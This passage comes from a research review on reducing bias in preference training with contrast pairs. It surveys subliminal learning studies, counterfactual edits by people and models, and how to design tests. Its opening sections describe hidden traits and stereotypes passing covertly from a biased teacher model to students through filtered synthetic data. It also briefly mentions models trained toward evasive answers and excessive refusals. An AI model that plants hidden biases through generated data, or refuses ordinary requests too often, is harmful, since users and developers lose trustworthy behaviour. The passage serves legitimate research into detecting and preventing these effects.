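Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called rank. With Qwen2.5 7B, the trait transferred at intermediate ranks and faded at very low and very high ones. In one series, Qwen chose wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it chose them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all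 the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, since the rank-32 student chose wolves only 12.9% of the time when the researchers removed the prompt it had seen in training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts the claim in that title. It reports that the effect does not require LoRA and that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models, while Nief and colleagues used models already trained to chat. LoRA therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may be decisive in one setting and not in the other.

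In August 2026, Cho, Kim and colleagues reported the effect for social stereotypes, which are closer to the concern here, in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*. They fine-tuned student models on stories and computer code from a deliberately biased teacher model, after filtering out every mention of the groups concerned. They then asked the students questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, such as who in a story had probably planted a bomb. The students chose the stereotyped answer more often than before fine-tuning, while their scores on general tests hardly changed. Stories from a teacher without a biased instruction had almost no effect (+0.89 points on the bias score).

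The paper describes this as transfer "across model architectures", which is easy to misread. In the main results, the effect occurs in three model families, but for two of them, Mistral and OLMo, the teacher came from the student's own family. In a separate comparison, those two students received stories from a Llama teacher instead, and the effect was far weaker. Other studies have made similar comparisons with different material.

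| Study | Material and trait | Teacher related to student | Teacher from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Stories; social stereotypes | Bias score +19.3 (Mistral), +13.5 (OLMo) | +6.6 (Mistral), −2.7 (OLMo) |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) | Numbers; liking cats | Names cats in 57% to 80% of answers | A few percent, up from zero |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) | Numbers; liking three animals | Some traits passed on | No clear transfer in either direction |
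| *Beyond Owls* (2026) | Answers to unrelated requests; skill at counting letters | Accuracy +16.8 points | No gain |

In all four, transfer was strongest between related models. They differ on whether anything transfers to an unrelated model, and differences in the amount and kind of data may partly explain this. The few percent in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* came after training on a million number sequences, with a single run per setting. Natural text may also transmit more than numbers do. The evidence for strong transfer between model families is still weak. Cho and colleagues highlight one stereotype that rose by 23.17 points in Mistral after training on Llama's stories, but elsewhere they give exactly the same figure for a different student, so one of the two may be a copying error.

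These findings favour an unrelated generator over a closely related one, but they apply only loosely to contrast pairs. In the studies by Nief and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, the students learned by imitating whole texts, without rejected examples. If one generator writes both halves of a pair, a hidden trace that is equal in both should largely cancel. A trace could survive if one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, a design that also lets style distinguish the two sets. Cho and colleagues list preference training as an open question.

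They also tried screening data for a hidden bias by testing whether the model finds the texts more probable after a statement of the suspected stereotype than after neutral statements of the same form. The screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. Like the pairs written against a named bias, it works only for a bias that someone already suspects.

### The assistant, a relative or a stranger

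None of these experiments settles whether the company should use its own assistant, a related model or an unrelated one to write the pairs. A clean comparison would change only which model writes the pairs, keep the prompts, judge, training method and general answer quality the same, and then measure a particular bias on an outside test set.

The closest results don't isolate the effect of using an unrelated generator, because the generators also differed in other ways. When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, the two pairs of generators from its own family lowered its average score. Two pairs from the Qwen family raised it by 0.46 and 0.67 points, but a pair from the Gemma family, also unrelated, lowered it by 0.53. The pairs also differed in size and answer length. By contrast, Irpan and colleagues found that Gemini lost much of its general knowledge when trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's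 answers and very little when trained on its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also a much older and weaker model, so the loss may have come from the lower quality of its answers rather than their unfamiliarity.

Goel and colleagues offer some support for choosing a model that errs differently. They had weaker models label training data for stronger ones, in 12 combinations, and the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike. They attribute this to the weaker model knowing things the stronger one doesn't. But the labels were answers to questions with known solutions, and a difference helps only when the other model is right. For example, a generator that blames every yellow leaf on blight would differ from the assistant on every tomato question without teaching it anything useful about doubt.

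So the company can't choose a generator by its maker or benchmark scores alone. It would do better to give each candidate a few hundred plant questions and see which one names overwatering and blight when it should. To mark the answers, it needs a list of the right causes from a source other than the models it is comparing.

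## Human-written pairs and other outside data

A plant specialist could write the tomato pair herself by taking the assistant's overconfident answer and changing only what makes it overconfident. She would add overwatering and blight, so the assistant wouldn't have to supply them. Researchers collected pairs like this before chat assistants were common, mostly to correct classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories. They found that people's edits can correct a bias, but that the edits also reflect people's own habits.

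### The smallest edit that changes the label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each rewrite had to fit the opposite label, make sense, and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker turned a "worst ever" scene in a sports film into a "wildest ever" one and raised the rating from three stars to eight. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%.

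A simple classifier that gives each word a weight, trained on 1,707 original reviews, labelled 80.0% of other original reviews correctly but only 51.0% of rewritten ones, about as well as guessing. It had learned shortcuts, such as treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review. Training on both originals and rewrites raised accuracy to 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on rewrites. Training on twice as many originals gave 85.1% and 54.3%, so the improvement on rewrites didn't come from having more data. BERT, a stronger language model, relied less on such shortcuts and labelled 82.2% of the rewrites correctly even when trained only on originals.

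The workers had no reason to change the word "horror", so it appeared in both a negative review and its positive rewrite. In preference training, a feature that both halves share keeps its weight. A classifier has to label each half separately, which has a different effect. If a feature has the same value f in both halves, training on the pair changes its weight as follows:

change in weight = step size × f × [1 − p(positive half) − p(negative half)]

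Here p is the classifier's probability that a text is positive. Suppose "horror" has a weight of −1, f and the step size are both 1, and the classifier has no other evidence about either text. It then gives each text a probability of s(−1), or about 0.27. The bracket is 1 − 2(0.27) = 0.46, so the weight moves from −1 to −0.54. More pairs like this would bring it closer to zero.

This is useful for "horror" but could harm the tomato company. Suppose the company uses the assistant's own pair to train a classifier for overconfidence, labelling one half "overconfident" and the other "measured". Both halves give nitrogen as the only cause, so the classifier would learn to ignore whether an answer names a single cause, which is a sign of overconfidence it needs. Preference training on the same pair would just have left the bias in place.

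Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tested models using small edits made by experts. A contrast set groups a test example with edited versions of it, to check whether a model changes its answer when it should. If the simple film-review classifier had been tested only on ordinary reviews, it would have scored 80.0%, and nobody would have seen that it relied on the wrong words.

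### People and models as editors

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits for detecting sexism and hate speech. The human edits came from earlier projects, in which trained crowdworkers wrote the sexism edits and experts wrote the hate speech edits. The machine edits, made to the same kinds of message, came from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5 Turbo), Flan-T5 with 0.8 billion parameters, and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 adapted to write counterfactuals.

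The researchers trained classifiers on equal amounts of data but varied who wrote the edits. Edits made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The researchers then tested the classifiers on messages from other projects, using three datasets for sexism and four for hate speech, along with HateCheck, a collection of difficult cases.

For RoBERTa, the best of the three types of classifier trained, human edits gave the best results on hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits gave the best results on sexism. ChatGPT's edits were nearly as good in both tasks, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. Human edits beat ChatGPT's on hate speech in all five training runs, and the mixture beat ChatGPT's on sexism by a statistically significant margin in four of five. Classifiers trained on human edits relied less on shortcuts, which made them slightly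 worse on messages from the original source.

The machine edits often failed to change the label. Two of the researchers read 100 edits from each model for each task and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had failed. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, so the other two models averaged about 79% and 84%. For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a generalisation about men and women.

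Flan-T5 changed an average of 2.6 words per message, slightly more than the 2.4 that people changed, so too few changes don't explain its failure on sexism. Unlike Flan-T5, people chose words that mattered to the label. ChatGPT changed 11.6 words, which helped it reach the new label but made the two messages in each pair differ in more ways.

Part of the human advantage came from checking, though. People had already removed invalid human edits, while Sen and colleagues assumed that every machine edit had changed the label, to imitate a fully automatic process. The study therefore compares checked human edits with unchecked machine edits. The filter for ChatGPT's refusals to write hateful messages caught only those containing a particular phrase, so some polite refusals went into the training data labelled as hate speech. The appendix also gives the same instruction for both tasks, to remove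 hate speech, so it is unclear how the models were asked to add it.

These generators are old, and a current model would probably avoid many of their mistakes. Some difficulty probably remains, since the newer models that Mayne and colleagues tested still usually failed when asked for the smallest edit.

In an appendix, Sen and colleagues used Flan-T5 to generate edits and also fine-tuned it on them as a classifier. Flan-T5 learned more from its own edits than RoBERTa had from the same edits. It also learned more than RoBERTa from Polyjuice's edits, so the difference may come from how Flan-T5 learns rather than from which model generated the data. The result is therefore not clear evidence against a shared blind spot. Human edits still worked best for hate speech, and the mixture worked best for sexism.

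This is weak evidence for or against shared blind spots. Most edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice had the wrong label, which could easily hide a subtler effect. The scores also cover all messages, but a shared blind spot would affect the ones Flan-T5 gets wrong. A better test would use correctly labelled edits from Flan-T5 and from an unrelated model, and compare results on the messages that Flan-T5 got wrong before training.

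### What people leave unedited

A person who edits a text usually picks one of several changes that would have worked. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a scene in which a woman stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true of the scene. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" would make it false. If every editor changes the verb, a classifier trained on the edits learns to rely on verbs and ignore numbers. The tomato classifier had the same problem, but here the human editors' choices cause it.

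To measure the effect, Joshi and He sorted human edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing words and adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows its accuracy on three kinds of edited example.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
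| Unedited examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs made by inserting words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

Training on insertions improved the model's performance on insertions but worsened it on the other two types of edit. Using more types of edit, with the total held at 1,400 examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset more than collecting more pairs of the same types did. Human-written pairs worked better than unedited examples up to about 2,000 examples, and worse beyond that.

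The human pairs also strengthened a known shortcut. Models doing this task tend to treat words like "not" as a sign of contradiction, and people often create a contradiction by adding such a word. On test examples that contained a negation but no contradiction, RoBERTa's accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited examples and 55.7% after training on human pairs.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported a similar result on the same task. Human-written pairs helped no more than an equal amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less reliable on difficult examples. The paper found no obvious value in paying crowdworkers for training pairs if editing a text takes as long as writing a new one, but it still recommended such pairs for testing.

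Looser edits may also be more instructive than the smallest ones. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had versions of GPT-2 rewrite sentences from film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The models had to keep the main things each sentence mentioned but could change the rest freely. These looser pairs worked better than the crowdworkers' pairs on most tests with product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, but worse when the test itself consisted of human rewrites.

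People also write faulty pairs. In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues examined four sets of paired sentences about stereotypes and found that the sets often lacked a clear account of what they measured. People also have preferences that a developer may not want. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers.

Human-written pairs also take money and time. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per rewrite and $0.15 per check, and a film review took about five minutes to rewrite. At that speed, 5,000 tomato pairs would take over 400 hours. A crowdworker might also blame nitrogen, as the model does, and a specialist who knows about blight would charge more.

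### When human errors are still useful

The usual reply to the objection that people are biased too is that their errors only have to differ from the model's. Suppose the assistant names a second cause in 10% of its answers and human writers do so in 40%. If each pair has a human answer as the chosen one and the assistant's answer as the rejected one, only the chosen answer names a second cause in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of pairs, and only the rejected answer does in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. Training therefore pushes the assistant toward naming a second cause, even though 60% of the human answers don't name one.

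Different people also make different edits. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared which words they changed. On average, the words both workers changed made up 25.5% of the words either changed, and this fell to 16.2% for the longest reviews. Several writers should therefore produce a wider range of edits than one, although Joshi and He's results show that even hundreds of crowdworkers miss some.

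Human-written pairs don't correct a bias when people and models share the habit behind it. Sen and colleagues found that both people and ChatGPT often made a sexist message acceptable by deleting the words about gender. A classifier trained on either set could learn to treat any mention of women as a sign of sexism, and combining the two sets wouldn't correct this. Before hiring writers, the tomato company should check that those writers name overwatering and blight more often than its assistant does.

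### Sharing the work between people and models

Developers can also use people or another outside source for only part of the work. The biases the pairs can correct depend on what that source supplies.

| Design | What comes from outside | Biases it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| A rewriter trained on human edits | Examples of the edit | The property that people edited |
| Human answers chosen, the model's rejected | The chosen half | Any bias on which the people do better, named or not |
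| People check model-written pairs | The verdict | Faults that a reader can see in the pairs |
| A rule limits what the generator may change | The boundary of the edit | A named property, with fewer accidental differences |
| Facts or program runs decide the label | The label | Errors that the check can detect |

Qian and colleagues took the first approach in 2022, training a rewriter on human edits that changed demographic details. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, started with a human-compiled list of paired words such as "man" and "woman", which takes less work to produce. Swapping words from a list is crude, and in one biography it turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

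Tokpo and Calders swapped gendered words using a word list, then had one model mask words that looked out of place, a second fill the gaps, and a third discard texts whose gender hadn't changed. They trained a rewriter on the results. It changed the gender in 99.0% of biographies, compared with 98.7% for the word list. The repair step could bring a stereotype back. If a model assigns "nurse" a low probability after "he", it may replace the word that made the example useful.

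Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), published in 2024, uses the second approach. The chosen answer in each pair comes from an existing set of good answers, such as human-written ones, and the model writes the rejected answer. After each round, the updated model writes new rejected answers. In the earlier arithmetic, each feature moves by the difference between the human answer and the model's. The pairs correct overconfidence wherever the human answers are less overconfident, without anyone having to identify it first. The correction stops once the two sets of answers are indistinguishable.

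The same applies to every other difference between people and the model. If the human writers are terse or make spelling mistakes, the assistant learns that too. Human wording can also cause problems because it is unfamiliar to the model, as Li and colleagues reported when human-written refusals made their small model refuse too often. Because people write every chosen answer, the model may learn their style instead of their better judgement, a problem Curci and colleagues found with fixed pairs of generators.

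Checking model-written pairs takes less work than writing them, but its value depends on how many are faulty. Sen and colleagues concluded that machine edits need human checks, but *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), which used pairs of images and captions, reports similar results whether or not the training data included pairs that human annotators had labelled incorrectly. That test measured how well a model matched images with captions, so it doesn't show that unchecked pairs are safe for correcting a bias. Checking also can't supply answers that the model never wrote.

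Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* that image generators often change more than the requested attribute. One produced a shirtless man when the keyword was "tattoo". Their method restricts the generator to repainting visible skin, so clothes and background stay the same.

Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They're All Doctors*, used similar masks and noticed that a generator's bias was weaker when the prompt named the attribute. A generator might favour one gender when asked for a "CEO", but much less when asked for a "male CEO" and a "female CEO". The tomato company could likewise specify which sentence may change and which causes it must mention. Any bias in the rest of the answer would remain in both halves of the pair.

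A label can come from facts rather than anyone's opinion, such as whether a program produces the right output. For the tomato assistant, the company could collect cases in which a laboratory had confirmed the cause. If the assistant sounded certain about nitrogen in 200 of them and was right in 100, it would fail the company's standard that nearly all such answers should be right. These records wouldn't show whether an answer was padded or flattering.

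### Using human effort for the test instead

A company that can't afford human-written training data may still be able to afford an outside test set, since 400 examples at five minutes each take about 33 hours. The company can then use the test set to check whether training on cheaper, model-written pairs reduced the bias.

The size of the test depends on how small a change the company needs to detect. For a rate p measured on n independent examples, the 95% margin is approximately:

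margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 judged pairs and a preference rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. It falls to about 5 points with 400 pairs and about 2.5 with 1,600. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs per bias, which is enough to detect a strong preference but not a small one.

Using the same questions before and after training makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an assistant is overconfident on 60 of 100 questions before training and 50 afterwards, because it improved on 15 and got worse on 5. The fall is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. With a different set of 100 questions each time, the margin would have been about 14 points, and the same fall could easily have been chance.

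The questions should include contrast sets. For example, two gardeners might both report yellow leaves, but one says the soil has been soaking wet for a week and the other gives a laboratory result that confirms a lack of nitrogen. The assistant passes only if it expresses doubt about nitrogen in the first case and confidence in the second, so an assistant that had learned to hedge everything would fail.

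The test should also come from a different process than the training data. Human rewrites have a recognisable style, and BERT distinguished them from original reviews 77.3% of the time. This may be one reason training on crowdworkers' pairs worked so well on tests that crowdworkers had written. Old public tests may also have been in a model's training data. That could explain why Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled messages well on older datasets but much worse on a sexism dataset released after its launch. The company should therefore write new questions, keep them private and avoid using final test scores to choose between training methods.

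A test written by the trained model would have the same gaps as its contrast pairs. The assistant might write questions mostly about symptoms for which it gives only one cause, and its answer key might list only nitrogen. An overconfident answer would then count as correct. Writing more questions wouldn't fix this, because the margin covers only sampling error. With 4,000 self-written questions, the margin would shrink to about 1.5 points, but the answer key would still leave out overwatering and blight.
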